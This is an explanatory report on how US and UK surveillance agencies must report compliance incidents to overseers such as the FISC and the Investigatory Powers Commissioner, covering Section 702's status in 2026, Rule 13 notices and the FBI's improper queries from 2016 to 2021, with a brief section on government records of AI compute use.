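# Mandatory reporting of compliance incidents to surveillance overseers

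## The overseers, the agencies and the records they hold

Mandatory reporting of compliance incidents requires an agency to tell an outside overseer when it breaks the law, a court order or its approved procedures while using surveillance powers. In the United States the overseer is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which approves and supervises foreign intelligence surveillance in secret. In the United Kingdom it is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC), a senior judge with a staff of inspectors.

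Agencies have to report themselves because hardly anyone else can. When police search a house, the owner usually finds out and can complain, sue or ask a judge to exclude the evidence, but a person whose emails an intelligence agency has read will normally never learn of it. Even people with good grounds for suspecting surveillance can be unable to challenge it in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge the main American programme because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would.

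Criminal trials are a partial exception, since prosecutors must give notice when they intend to use surveillance material. In its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, lists six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave such notice for certain foreign intelligence surveillance material, up from two in 2024. It also estimates that the main programme had 349,823 surveillance targets in 2025. Most of those targets are foreigners who will never appear in an American court, so the ratio of the two figures means little, but trials clearly will not reveal most mistakes.

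### How Section 702 works

The programme is named after Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed FISA in 1978 and added Section 702 in 2008. Under the older parts of the Act, the government generally has to get a separate court order for each target by showing probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual court orders.

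The court instead approves a certification, a document in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set out the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures that agencies will follow in choosing targets, handling the results and searching them. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's briefing, lists the current kinds as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international narcotics. Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the review in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government usually sent a draft about a month ahead, and several of the court's lawyers read it and passed back any concerns. Once the final version arrived, a judge had 30 days to approve it or to order the government to fix the defects or stop. An approval lasts up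 to a year. The agencies then choose several hundred thousand targets under the approved procedures.

In a hypothetical case, a broker in Istanbul arranges sales of missile parts and uses an email account with an American provider. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) concludes that the broker is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to send or receive intelligence of an approved kind. The provider is already under a directive, a standing government order to assist, so it must hand over the account's messages. Some of them are to and from a machine-tool dealer in Ohio. She is a U.S. person, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, associations with a substantial number of such members, and companies incorporated in the United States. The government may not target her under Section 702, but it still obtains the messages she exchanges with the broker. Officials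 call this incidental collection.

The messages go into agency databases in raw or "unminimized" form, before anyone has applied the minimization procedures, which limit how agencies keep, use and share information about U.S. persons. If an analyst later writes a report on the broker, minimization will usually replace the dealer's name with "a U.S. person". Four agencies receive unminimized Section 702 data: the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Counterterrorism Center and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The FBI gets messages only for targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation. Those were about 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Based on ODNI's count of targets for that year, that is about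 10,700 people and groups.

Months later, an FBI analyst types the dealer's email address into the FBI's search system. This is a query, meaning a search of unminimized data using a term such as a name, phone number or email address. It is a U.S. person query because the term identifies an American. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and frame the search to avoid pulling in other material needlessly. Before seeing any results, the analyst must also opt in to Section 702 data, write down the justification and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney. Because these duties apply to queries, it matters what counts as one. The FBI recorded 7,413 U.S. person queries in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024, according to ODNI.

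If the analyst has no such facts and runs the search out of curiosity about the dealer, who is a neighbour, the search is a compliance incident. The dealer will not know about it, and neither will her email provider, which handed over the messages long ago and cannot see into the FBI's systems. The only record of the search is an entry in an FBI log, if the system made one.

### The court and the lawyers who report to it

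The FISC has eleven members, all federal district judges designated by the Chief Justice. Walton said one of them was on duty in Washington each week, with a small legal staff. Three more judges make up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (FISCR), which hears appeals, and a case can go from there to the Supreme Court. ODNI's list of the FISC's strong formal powers includes ordering reports on every compliance incident that anyone identifies, holding hearings, demanding remedies, and limiting or ending the government's authority to use FISA, but it does not include inspecting agencies on site.

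The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) is mainly responsible for finding compliance incidents. Lawyers in its Office of Intelligence audit the FBI's queries, including every U.S. person query, within 180 days, and Rule 13(b) of the court's rules requires NSD to disclose any noncompliance that the government discovers. The same office represents the government before the court, so the lawyers who request surveillance powers also tell the court when agencies have abused them. Walton explained that when he wrote of the court's dealings with "the government", he meant attorneys in this office.

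The Inspector General's office credits NSD's staff with finding and reporting many of the FBI's improper queries. But there are few independent checks on NSD's judgments. The Inspector General's review relied on them to determine which queries broke the rules, rather than assessing individual queries itself. The office also warned that NSD does not review all FBI queries, and so may miss a query about an American that the analyst did not label as one.

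The court seldom hears from outsiders because its proceedings are *ex parte*, meaning that only the government appears. A company that receives a directive can contest it, but Walton could name just one that had fought a directive on its substance, Yahoo in 2007, under the law that preceded Section 702. Since then Congress has provided for *amici curiae*, outside experts whom the court can appoint to argue for privacy or explain technology. They have influenced the rules. In 2018 the FISC endorsed their proposal that FBI staff write down a justification before seeing the results of a U.S. person query. But an amicus argues about facts already before the court, and would have no way of knowing about the analyst and the neighbour.

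### The British arrangement

In Britain, the inspectors work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC). The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the IPC and a group of Judicial Commissioners. The Prime Minister appoints them all, and each must hold or have held high judicial office. Their first job is to approve warrants. For example, a minister who decides to issue an interception warrant must get a Judicial Commissioner's agreement before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. Officials call this procedure the "double lock".

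They also check what happens afterwards. Inspectors from the Commissioner's office (IPCO) visit the intelligence agencies, police forces, local councils and several hundred other public bodies, read case files and question staff. Inspectors can find errors that nobody has reported, which the FISC is poorly equipped to do. But they have so many bodies to cover that they can read only a sample of the files, and public authorities must still report their own errors to the Commissioner.

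People who think they have been victims can complain to a separate body, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Complaining is free, and complainants do not have to prove that any surveillance took place, which removes the obstacle that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. The Tribunal can demand secret documents from the agencies, award compensation, quash warrants and order the destruction of records. When it does not find for the complainant, it generally says only that, without revealing whether there was any surveillance. People have to suspect something before they complain, however, and most victims of an error with no visible effects do not. The Commissioner can tell them about the error, and must do so for some errors that cause serious harm.

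### Compute records

Officials outside surveillance agencies also hold sensitive files that their subjects cannot see. A compute record is information that a government or a cloud provider holds about who uses AI chips or computing power, how much they use and for what purpose. AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. One example of a compute record is a cloud company's usage log showing that a customer rented 8,000 chips for eleven weeks. Another is an export licence file that records the buyer, the number of chips, the building they will go into and their stated purpose. A third is a developer's notice to a regulator about a large training run.

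These records are worth money, even though none of them contains anyone's private messages. A rival could work out from the usage log that a new model was coming and roughly how large it was. An official with access might pass the log entry to a friend at a competing firm, trade shares on it, or look up a company that had annoyed a minister.

The company would be in much the same position as the dealer in Ohio. It knows that it applied for an export licence, but it cannot see who opened the file or why. If the record came from its cloud provider, it may not know that the government has a copy. Any damage would look like a lost contract or a competitor's lucky timing, which can always be explained innocently. Companies have some advantages over individuals, since they have lawyers and often know what they have filed, and an overseer could probably tell them more than it could tell the target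 of an intelligence operation. They still depend on whoever holds the access log to find out who opened a file. An American AI company is a U.S. person under FISA, but that helps only where officials obtained the information under FISA, and they obtain a licence file another way.

### Where Section 702 stands

In the United States, Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 with the rest of Title VII of FISA, after two short extensions in the spring. Collection has continued under a transition clause that keeps any order, authorisation or directive already in force valid until its own expiry date. The Congressional Research Service described the clause ten days after the lapse in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISC approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so they run to March 2027, according to *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a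 paper from the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the programme. The Congressional Research Service reported the approval more cautiously, citing lawmakers and their aides, because the order itself was still secret.

Companies have an incentive to keep cooperating, though some in Congress feared they would stop. The Brennan Center points out that a company defying a valid directive risks fines of $250,000 a day or more, while one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits. The Yahoo case also provides a precedent. The law behind Yahoo's directives had expired by the time the FISC ruled in 2008, but the court held that the directives survived under a similar clause and that it could still enforce them. The Brennan Center treats the question as settled, which is a little strong because the FISCR upheld the result without addressing jurisdiction. Congress has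 since made the clause firmer, however. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that advocates on all sides expected any company's challenge to fail in the end. There was more doubt about whether agencies could add new targets under the old certifications, a concern Defense One (2026) reported in the week of the lapse.

Congress had not renewed the law by late November. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because after that "it's going to be a very different 702". Sledge (2026) wrote in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that opponents were holding out for major reforms, above all a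 warrant requirement. On 4 December, the news summary *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described the law as lapsed, although its information on the defence bill was more than two weeks old.

If no legislation passes and the certifications expire, the government will generally have to return to seeking a separate FISC order for each target. Until then, the Congressional Research Service notes, Title VII still applies to the surviving orders and directives, and the FISC still oversees them. An FBI analyst who runs an improper search this winter breaks the same rules as before the lapse, and NSD must still report it to the court.

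## What US agencies must report to the surveillance court, and how a report is closed

Rule 13 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) requires the government to tell the court about that search. The rules govern everything the court handles, including wiretaps on individual suspected spies, and their legal basis is a part of FISA that has not lapsed.

Part (a) of Rule 13 requires the government to correct the record if it discovers that one of its submissions to the court misstated or left out a material fact. Part (b) applies when the government discovers that someone has used a power in a way that broke the terms of the court's approval or any applicable law. Those terms include the query procedures, so the search for the neighbour falls under part (b). Part (a) would also apply if NSD had assured the court that the FBI's system logs every such search,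 and some searches turned out to leave no log entry.

Either way, the government must write "immediately" to the judge who received the original submission. A notice of non-compliance must describe the breach, the facts around it, any change the government has made or proposes in how it uses the power, and what it proposes to do with the information it obtained. A notice under part (a) must contain the same kinds of detail, plus any correction the record needs.

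Only part (a) has a threshold of importance. Under part (b) the government must report every breach it discovers, however minor, so NSD doesn't have to guess which ones the judges would care about. This produces many notices. The court renewed the Section 702 certifications in March 2025, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) lists 33 notices about FBI queries alone between July 2024 and February 2025.

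"Immediately" has no number of days attached to it. It also runs from discovery, so the rule puts no pressure on an agency that never checks. Nor does the rule settle whose discovery starts the clock. It could be the FBI supervisor who notices an odd search, or the NSD lawyer who hears about it three weeks later. In his letter to the Senate, Walton read the duty broadly in another respect, as covering breaches by anyone who acts under a court order. On that reading, a phone company that hands over too much can create an incident that the government has to report. (His letter calls the provision Rule 13(a), but the printed rules number it 13(b).)

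Rule 11 also requires the government to send the court a memorandum before using a new surveillance or search technique. The memorandum must explain the technique, the likely circumstances of its use, any legal issues and the proposed minimization procedures.

### Reports to Congress and the White House

Congress gets its reports more slowly. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence must assess compliance with the Section 702 procedures for every six-month period and send the results to the court and the relevant congressional committees. A joint team from the Justice Department and ODNI does the assessments, according to ODNI's *Release of the 19th Joint Assessment of Section 702 Compliance*. ODNI says they contain compliance statistics and narratives, and cover the agencies' training and efforts to prevent repeat incidents. The Attorney General also sends Congress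 a separate report on Section 702 every six months, and the Justice Department and ODNI have sent the two together. Both duties come from the lapsed Title VII, so they should last as long as the surviving certifications do.

The assessments are useful for following trends, but they appear long after the periods they cover. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the federal watchdog's staff published while the Board had too few members to vote, takes its targeting figures from them. From 2021 through 2024, the NSA complied with its targeting procedures at least 99.82 percent of the time and the FBI at least 99.96 percent. According to the same report, the assessment for June to November 2022 is dated September 2024, almost two years after the period ended, and the one for June to November 2024 is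 dated February 2026. ODNI (2025) did not release a redacted version of the 2022 assessment to the public until July 2025.

Court rulings can reach Congress faster. The U.S. Code requires a report every six months that summarises significant legal interpretations and includes copies of the decisions containing them. The Justice Department must also give the committees, within 45 days, any opinion with a significant or novel reading of the law. The March 2025 opinion met that test, according to ODNI (2025), which published a redacted version that September. Because the test concerns legal novelty, an opinion about a very large error under settled law might not qualify. Congress has also created a special and possibly faster route for one kind of incident. Under the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 (RISAA), the FBI must make certain reports to Congress if it runs a query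 about a member of Congress, according to ODNI's *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026).

Agencies also report to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small committee of people from outside government who advise the President. Executive Order 13462, from 2008, tells agency heads to report intelligence activities that they have reason to believe may be unlawful or contrary to an executive order. A reasonable suspicion is enough, which is a lower bar than Rule 13 sets, and the duty also covers surveillance that the court does not supervise. But the Board works for the President, who is also in charge of the agencies.

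### From the first report to the final notice

NSD can report only what it learns about, so some of the court-approved procedures set deadlines for the agencies to notify it. Suppose the broker in Istanbul flies to Chicago, where Section 702 does not permit targeting. When the NSA learns of the trip, it must stop collecting from the broker's account "without delay" and notify NSD and two offices at ODNI within five business days. NSD then examines whether anyone broke the rules. Perhaps nobody did if the NSA had no way of knowing about the trip, but if an analyst had read the broker's flight booking and done nothing, NSD would have an incident to report.

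Walton explained that because the rule requires immediate notice, NSD typically first files a preliminary notice with whatever facts it has. The court's legal staff read these notices as they arrive and bring significant ones to a judge. The court may then ask questions by telephone or call a meeting or a hearing, and NSD files supplemental notices as it learns more. NSD normally files a final notice once it has the relevant facts and the agency has destroyed anything it collected without authority.

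NSD also sends the court a quarterly report on Section 702 compliance, which brings together the incidents of the past three months and adds statistics that the court has ordered. These include the number of batch jobs that FBI staff ran without a lawyer's prior approval. A batch job is a single action that runs many query terms under one justification. The report for September to November 2024 was at least 101 pages long. The court's staff follow up on these reports, sometimes months later. According to the Department of Justice's *Update Regarding Compliance Incidents* (2014), NSD met them on 17 July 2014 to discuss incidents from three successive quarterly reports, the earliest from December 2013. The written update went to the court 13 days later.

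A fairly minor FBI incident went through most of these stages in late 2024. One of the FBI's systems had an alert that automatically marked empty items to help staff manage their work. The deletion software could treat a marked item as if a person had reviewed it, and the FBI is allowed to keep reviewed items for longer. On 1 October, NSD told the court in a supplemental notice that some of the "empty" items were not empty, including emails with nothing in the body but information in the header. The FBI had switched off the alert by 22 October, and NSD filed a final notice on 23 December.

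Even then, the FBI did not know how much data it had kept too long, because it could not tell the automatic marks from the others. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decided that the intrusion on privacy was probably not substantial. It did not ask for further reports on the matter in the published part of its order, so an incident can end without anyone establishing its size.

The judge decides whether a matter is over, even if NSD calls a notice final. In another incident in the same opinion, an NSA system automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers that the NSA was already targeting under Executive Order 12333, which governs surveillance outside FISA. That order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so some of the searches might have failed FISA's standard for queries. In September 2024 the court found the government's answers insufficient. It told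 the government that if the investigation was still open in October, the government must address whether the NSA could suspend the searches.

The government replied in October that suspension would significantly degrade the NSA's intelligence reporting. In December it filed what it presented as a final notice. It conceded that the definitions differed, but said internal policies kept the NSA's targeting narrow enough in practice that the difference had not caused any improper queries. The judge did not think the information supplied fully supported this. The government had until 1 May 2025 to explain the policies properly and to say whether the system could end up using Americans' identifiers as search terms.

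Other matters end because the court stops requiring reports on them. Each year's opinion restates the reporting duties that the judge wants to keep. The March 2025 order released the government from any duty in earlier Section 702 opinions and orders that the new order did not repeat.

### Seventy-two million items past their deletion date

The FBI generally has to remove unreviewed raw Section 702 data within five years after the certification used to collect it expires. Software does most of this work. In November 2020, an update to an FBI system apparently contained a coding error that stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chat records without attachments. As a result, the FBI kept 72,391,011 "products" (individual items such as an email) for too long. Some came from Section 702 collection under six certifications from 2015 and 2016, and others from traditional FISA wiretaps and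 searches.

The total is a poor guide to the harm, since an unread email in a database does much less damage than one that somebody opens and passes on. By September 2024 the government had reported that FBI personnel had reviewed over-retained data from 951 Section 702 selectors, which are email accounts or other identifiers that an agency targets. The court wanted to know more, and on 23 December the government reported that staff had accessed 130,514 products after their deletion dates, about 0.18 percent of the total, and that this had led to 193 disseminations, in which the FBI shared information from them. The December figures cover all types of FISA collection, and the government gave no separate count for Section 702.

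The FBI purged the unread products first. It kept the ones that staff had reviewed so it could trace any reports that had used their contents, but only technical personnel could see them. By late December it had deleted all but 380, which it was keeping because of litigation or until it had finished recalling the reports. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court still did not treat the matter as closed. It ordered an update by 1 May 2025 and, if the work was unfinished by then, further updates every 90 days.

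This could happen without anyone misusing the data. An analyst who ran a proper query in 2023 could have turned up a 2015 email that the FBI should already have deleted. An auditor reviewing that query would probably have found nothing wrong with it, because the query was justified and the problem was the age of the email. To catch this kind of error, someone has to compare what is in the database with what the deletion rules allow. A count of items past their deletion date would have revealed it.

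### Late notifications from the NSA

Between June and August 2024, the NSA missed the five-business-day deadline 63 times, in cases involving about 22 targets. On 27 August, it began moving its compliance reporting to a new computer system. Between September and November, it missed the deadline 889 times, in cases involving about 231 targets, and the average delay was about 11 business days. In 828 of those cases, someone had used a targeted account inside the United States, or the NSA could not resolve conflicting information about the target's location. In the other 61, the target turned out to be a U.S. person.

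The court approves the deadline as part of the targeting procedures, so missing it is itself a breach. NSD filed a preliminary notice on 19 November, twelve weeks after the changeover began. Whether that counts as "immediately" depends on when someone noticed the pattern.

The government told the court that the new system had not prevented NSA staff from making reports, caused more targeting errors or made the NSA slower to stop collecting. If that is right, the effect on the people concerned was probably small. Oversight still suffered, because NSD has to look into each case to find out whether there was a violation, and it could not do that or report any violation to the court until it heard from the NSA.

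The severity of the system's failure is hard to judge without the total number of notifications. If the NSA sent 1,000 in those three months, nearly all were late, but if it sent 20,000, the great majority arrived on time. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to report on the investigation, the repairs and how long the repairs would take. The first report was due by 1 June 2025, with another due every 90 days until the government had resolved the problem.

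### Purging data and recalling reports

Every Rule 13 notice must address what will happen to the information. Usually the agency purges it, which means deleting it from its systems. If the collection itself was unlawful, the agency has another reason to delete the information, because criminal law bans its use. But agencies cannot always purge at once. A lawsuit or prosecution may require them to preserve the data, and the government must give the court a yearly list of such cases and the information preserved for each. An agency may also need the data for a while to trace where else it has gone, as the FBI found.

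If the information has already gone into an intelligence report, the agency must recall the report. ICPM 200 (01), a policy memorandum for the whole intelligence community, sets out the process. The agency issues a recall notice, and every recipient must then take certain steps.

Recalling a report is harder than deleting the original data because other people now have the information. Suppose an FBI report names the machine-tool dealer in Ohio, and an official in another department copies a sentence about her into a briefing. Deleting her original email from the FBI's database leaves that sentence in the briefing, and recalling the report helps only if the official remembers where the sentence came from.

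In February 2025, ODNI assured the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that intelligence agencies knew when they had to issue a recall notice and what recipients had to do. But the agencies were still working out how to reach recipients outside the four that handle raw Section 702 data. ODNI was also investigating systems that might contain information from reports even though they are not mainly for storing them, and it had not yet confirmed that every agency could track recalls without gaps. The court asked for another update by 30 January 2026, including any incidents in which the process had failed.

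### What the court can do

Rule 13 sets no penalty for a late or incomplete notice. Walton pointed instead to a section of FISA that empowers the court to ensure compliance with its orders. The court's rules include a contempt procedure, but it applies when a person or company disobeys an order and the government asks the court to punish them.

The court most often responds to an incident by demanding more information. Under Rule 5, a judge can order the government to supply anything the judge considers necessary for a pending matter. The March 2025 order set deadlines to keep the government working on several unresolved problems. One involved user activity monitoring, in which agencies record what their staff do on government computers. These recordings can capture raw Section 702 data, and the FBI had not recently enforced the training requirement for people with access to them.

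| Subject | Next report due | Further reports |
|---|---|---|
| FBI data kept too long | 1 May 2025 | Every 90 days if unfinished |
| NSA's automatic searches | 1 May 2025 | None set |
| Late NSA notifications | 1 June 2025 | Every 90 days until resolved |
| FBI training on monitoring data | 1 June 2025 | Every 90 days until complete |
| Recall of reports | 30 January 2026 | None set |
| User activity monitoring in general | 5 March 2027 | Every two years |

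These demands can bring out new information. The court knew in September 2024 that FBI staff had looked at some of the over-retained data, but it learned of the 130,514 products and 193 disseminations only after it ordered a further report. Repeated updates also make it harder for an agency to delay a repair. The remedy is weak in one respect, because the court still depends on the government to investigate itself and report what it finds.

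A judge can also attach conditions to an approval. Walton wrote that judges may shorten the period the government requested for an individual wiretap or add special minimization requirements. The March 2025 order has a standing condition on upstream collection, which takes communications as they cross the internet backbone. The NSA may not give the FBI, the CIA or the National Counterterrorism Center raw data from upstream internet collection unless the government first submits new minimization procedures for the court to review.

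Judges sometimes order an agency to take specific steps to fix an incident or, less often, to stop the activity. An agency may stop before a judge has to intervene. For example, the FBI switched off its participants filter, a search tool that had been running queries without treating them as queries, at NSD's direction.

The court has the most power over Section 702 during its yearly review. If it finds a legal defect, it must order the government to either fix it within 30 days or stop, and the government chooses which. The court also reviews whether agencies are likely to follow the procedures in practice, and it looks at past incidents to decide. The FISCR confirmed in 2019 that it may do so. A series of reported incidents could therefore put a whole certification at risk, even if each one was small.

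A fault in the text of the procedures is easier to deal with this way. In February 2025, the court objected to the procedures for a new certification on drug trafficking. Under FISA, information about a foreigner can count as foreign intelligence if it merely relates to protecting the country from a threat, but information about a U.S. person must be necessary for that purpose. The proposed procedures did not spell out this difference, which the court considered a serious omission because the new certification was likely to bring in many irrelevant communications involving Americans. The court suggested adding the stricter standard, with practical guidance, and tightening the rules on sharing evidence of ordinary drug crimes. By April, it had approved the government's amended version, according to ODNI (2025).

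Outside Section 702, a judge can simply turn down an application. ODNI (2025) disclosed in July that the court had denied a request that January to use a particular surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet FISA's requirements. The judge must give written reasons for a denial, and any later submission on the same matter must go back to that judge, so the government cannot seek a different one. Formal refusals are rare. Walton objected in 2013 that the official approval rate, then above 99 percent, covered only final applications. It left out the many applications that were changed or never reached that stage, often because the court's staff had told the government that a judge was unlikely to approve them.

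The judge found the agencies' responses to recent incidents reasonable in most respects and concluded that, "on balance", they were likely to apply the procedures lawfully, so neither the over-retained data nor the late notifications led to a refusal. That seems defensible, because the government was already fixing both problems and an order to correct them would have added little beyond a firm date. Ending the surveillance would have meant losing coverage of hundreds of thousands of targets because of a software error and late notifications.

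## How the FBI's improper searches came to light, 2016–2021

From about 2016, NSD's lawyers found a growing number of FBI queries that broke the rules. They found many on visits to FBI field offices, where they read a sample of recent queries and questioned the staff who had run them. Some were for personal reasons, like the search for the neighbour, but far more were run for work by employees who misunderstood or ignored the rules.

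### What makes a query proper

The standard had the same three parts as today: an authorised purpose, a factual basis and a reasonable design. The main difference was that the purpose could be to find either foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, until Congress banned most crime-only searches in 2024.

Suppose the broker in Istanbul tells a customer that a woman in Ohio can supply a milling machine precise enough for missile parts. An FBI analyst identifies the woman from a shipping record and searches for her business email address. The analyst is seeking foreign intelligence, the message and the shipping record provide the factual basis, and the address is specific to the woman. The query is proper even if it finds nothing, because the standard depends on what the analyst knew before searching.

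Now suppose the analyst gets the attendance list of a trade fair where the dealer had a stand, and searches for all 900 email addresses on it. The purpose is the same and each address is just as specific, but nothing suggests that any particular visitor knew the broker. The analyst needs a reasonable basis for searching each address, so it isn't enough that someone among 900 people in the machine-tool trade probably did. When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2020) ordered statistics on batch jobs, it asked how often the FBI had lacked a reasonable basis for searching "each individual identifier". The largest violations that NSD reported were searches of this kind.

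### The searches of 2017 and 2018

NSD's findings reached the court in separate notices from April 2017 onward. The court had no yearly application in which to consider them together until 2018. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* explains that the government submitted no certifications in 2017 because the previous approval ran until April 2018. Judge James Boasberg described the pattern in an opinion of 18 October 2018.

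The largest incident was then almost 19 months old. Between 24 and 27 March 2017, FBI staff searched for more than 70,000 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email accounts, associated with people who had access to FBI buildings and computer systems. The FBI's lawyers had advised against running the searches without approval from both them and NSD. On one day that December, the FBI ran 6,800 queries using Social Security numbers, The Daily Beast reported when the ruling became public.

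*How Twelve Years of Warning and Six Years of Plodding Reform Finally*, a post on emptywheel, a blog that follows surveillance law closely, also lists searches from 2018. In February, FBI staff ran about 30 queries on potential sources (people who might give the FBI information) and another 45 on people they were vetting as sources. Before 13 April, an FBI unit searched metadata, which records who contacted whom and when, for 57,000 identifiers of people who worked at a particular place.

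Three of these episodes account for about 134,000 identifiers, so the totals reflect the size of a few lists more than the number of employees who broke the rules. The opinion also mentioned a small number of searches for personal reasons, including one case in which a contract linguist looked up himself, other FBI employees and relatives.

The government blamed many of the errors on staff who fundamentally misunderstood the standard. This explanation is plausible for the searches on potential sources, because an agent may think it prudent to check someone's background before relying on them and not realise that prudence is not a factual basis for a search. It is a poor explanation for the March 2017 search, because the staff responsible went ahead despite legal advice.

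The number of improper queries found may have risen because NSD looked harder or asked better questions, rather than because the FBI was running more of them. In 2017, the FBI ran about 3.1 million queries on one of its systems alone and did not mark which of them concerned Americans, so nobody could work out what share broke the rules.

### Why the court wanted written reasons

Boasberg approved most of what the government had asked for but found two faults in the FBI's procedures. One was that the FBI proposed to log every query without marking which ones used an American's name or address. Boasberg ruled that this did not satisfy a law Congress had passed in January 2018, which required the agencies to keep a record of each U.S. person query term.

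The other fault was that employees did not have to write down why they were running a query. An NSD lawyer reading the log would see that an analyst had searched for the dealer's email address, but not what the analyst had known about her at the time. To find out, the lawyer had to ask, perhaps months later, and rely on the analyst's memory. That might work for one search, but NSD could not ask about millions of them.

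NSD also visited only some offices each year, so an office could go two years or more without a visit. Boasberg concluded that the overseers could easily have missed other violations, including some involving large numbers of Americans.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the FISC judges Section 702 partly by whether its safeguards protect Americans well enough from error and abuse. The FBI's query standard was sound as written, but staff had repeatedly ignored or misunderstood it, and the overseers could not reliably tell how often. Boasberg held that the procedures, as the FBI carried them out, did not satisfy either FISA's minimization requirements or the Fourth Amendment.

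Boasberg's remedy was the *amici*'s proposal that FBI staff write down their reasons before reading the results of a U.S. person query. The government objected that this would slow down national security investigations. Boasberg thought the burden was manageable, since staff would have to write an explanation only when they wanted to open the results. He expected the requirement to make them think about the standard first and to give NSD an explanation to check.

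Even a false or careless written reason records what the employee claimed to know before seeing the results, which makes it harder to invent a better explanation afterwards.

The public could not follow these events as they happened. The government published Boasberg's ruling in October 2019, a year after he issued it. Congress had already renewed Section 702 in January 2018, ten months after the search for 70,000 identifiers.

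### What the appeal decided

The government appealed to the FISCR, which ruled on 12 July 2019 and agreed with Boasberg about the records. The judges held that the FBI had to identify which query terms referred to U.S. persons, because otherwise the record would be of little use for the oversight Congress intended. They rejected the government's argument that a log of all queries necessarily contained a record of each U.S. person query.

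The FISCR found one defect that forced the FBI to rewrite its procedures, so it did not decide whether FISA's minimization requirements or the Fourth Amendment required the FBI to record its reasons.

The FBI adopted both changes anyway. According to a Georgetown Law summary, the FISC approved the amended procedures on 4 September 2019. Boasberg had his safeguard, but no appeal court had ruled that the law required it, so a later administration could have tried to drop it. Congress removed most of that risk in 2024 by writing the requirement into the statute.

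When the FISCR ruled, neither court knew about some of that summer's violations. emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020) lists when the reports arrived. On 6 September, NSD reported violations from July. On 18 September, the day after the government submitted its next yearly application, NSD reported violations from June. On 25 November, 11 days before the court ruled on that application, it reported a very large search from August.

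The blog points out how convenient this was for the government. NSD may have needed the time to establish what had happened, so the dates alone do not show a deliberate delay. Either way, they show that a court can decide a compliance question while one party still holds the most relevant new evidence.

### Sixteen thousand people, seven links

In August 2019, the FBI ran a batch search on about 16,000 people, only seven of whom had an apparent link that could justify a query. The FBI maintained that all 16,000 searches met the standard, but Boasberg rejected that position in his opinion of 6 December 2019.

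The judge still approved the certifications. The FBI had just changed its systems, in late November, to require written reasons, and he expected the change to help. A year later, in November 2020, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described new violations and said that the FBI's failure to apply the standard was "more pervasive than was previously believed", but it approved the procedures again.

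Several of the new cases were background checks. Between April and July 2019, a technical specialist at one field office searched Section 702 data for people who had asked to join the FBI's "Citizens Academy", a programme that teaches business, religious and community leaders about federal law enforcement. The specialist also searched for people who came to the office to make repairs, offer a tip or report being the victim of a crime. None of these activities is a reason to expect a foreign intelligence database to contain information about the person.

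In other cases, staff had not meant to search the data at all. One analyst ran 110 queries for an analytic paper without meaning to search raw FISA data. The FBI's search page included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and the opt-out expired after 30 minutes. An employee who forgot to renew it could therefore break the rules by running what seemed to be an ordinary search for a name.

The court had little evidence about whether the requirement for written reasons was working. Most of the reported queries predated the new system, and NSD and ODNI, which normally collected the evidence, had suspended visits to FBI offices because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The judge accepted the procedures "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". It would have been hard to reject a new safeguard because of failures under the old system, but with visits suspended, the lack of reported violations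 was weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

The safeguard itself also had a gap. From late November 2019 until 7 October 2020, a feature for running batch jobs let users read Section 702 results without giving a reason, and did not record whether their search terms referred to U.S. persons. About 92 people used it for roughly 353 batch jobs. The fault went undetected or unreported for nearly a year, although the largest known violations had come from batch searches. The court ordered quarterly figures on batch jobs from then on.

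### Searches for evidence of ordinary crimes

Congress also required the FBI to get a FISC order, except in emergencies, before reading the contents of results from some U.S. person queries. This rule applied when the query was not designed to find foreign intelligence and was made in a formally opened criminal investigation unrelated to national security. The court separately asked the government to report crime-only queries outside this rule, such as those from the early stages of an investigation.

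By November 2020 the government had never applied for an order, but one NSD review had found 40 queries for investigations into health-care fraud, organised crime, violent gangs, domestic terrorism, and public corruption and bribery. None related to national security, and they returned many Section 702 items. Reviewers found similar violations at seven field offices, and the court thought such violations had probably occurred across the FBI.

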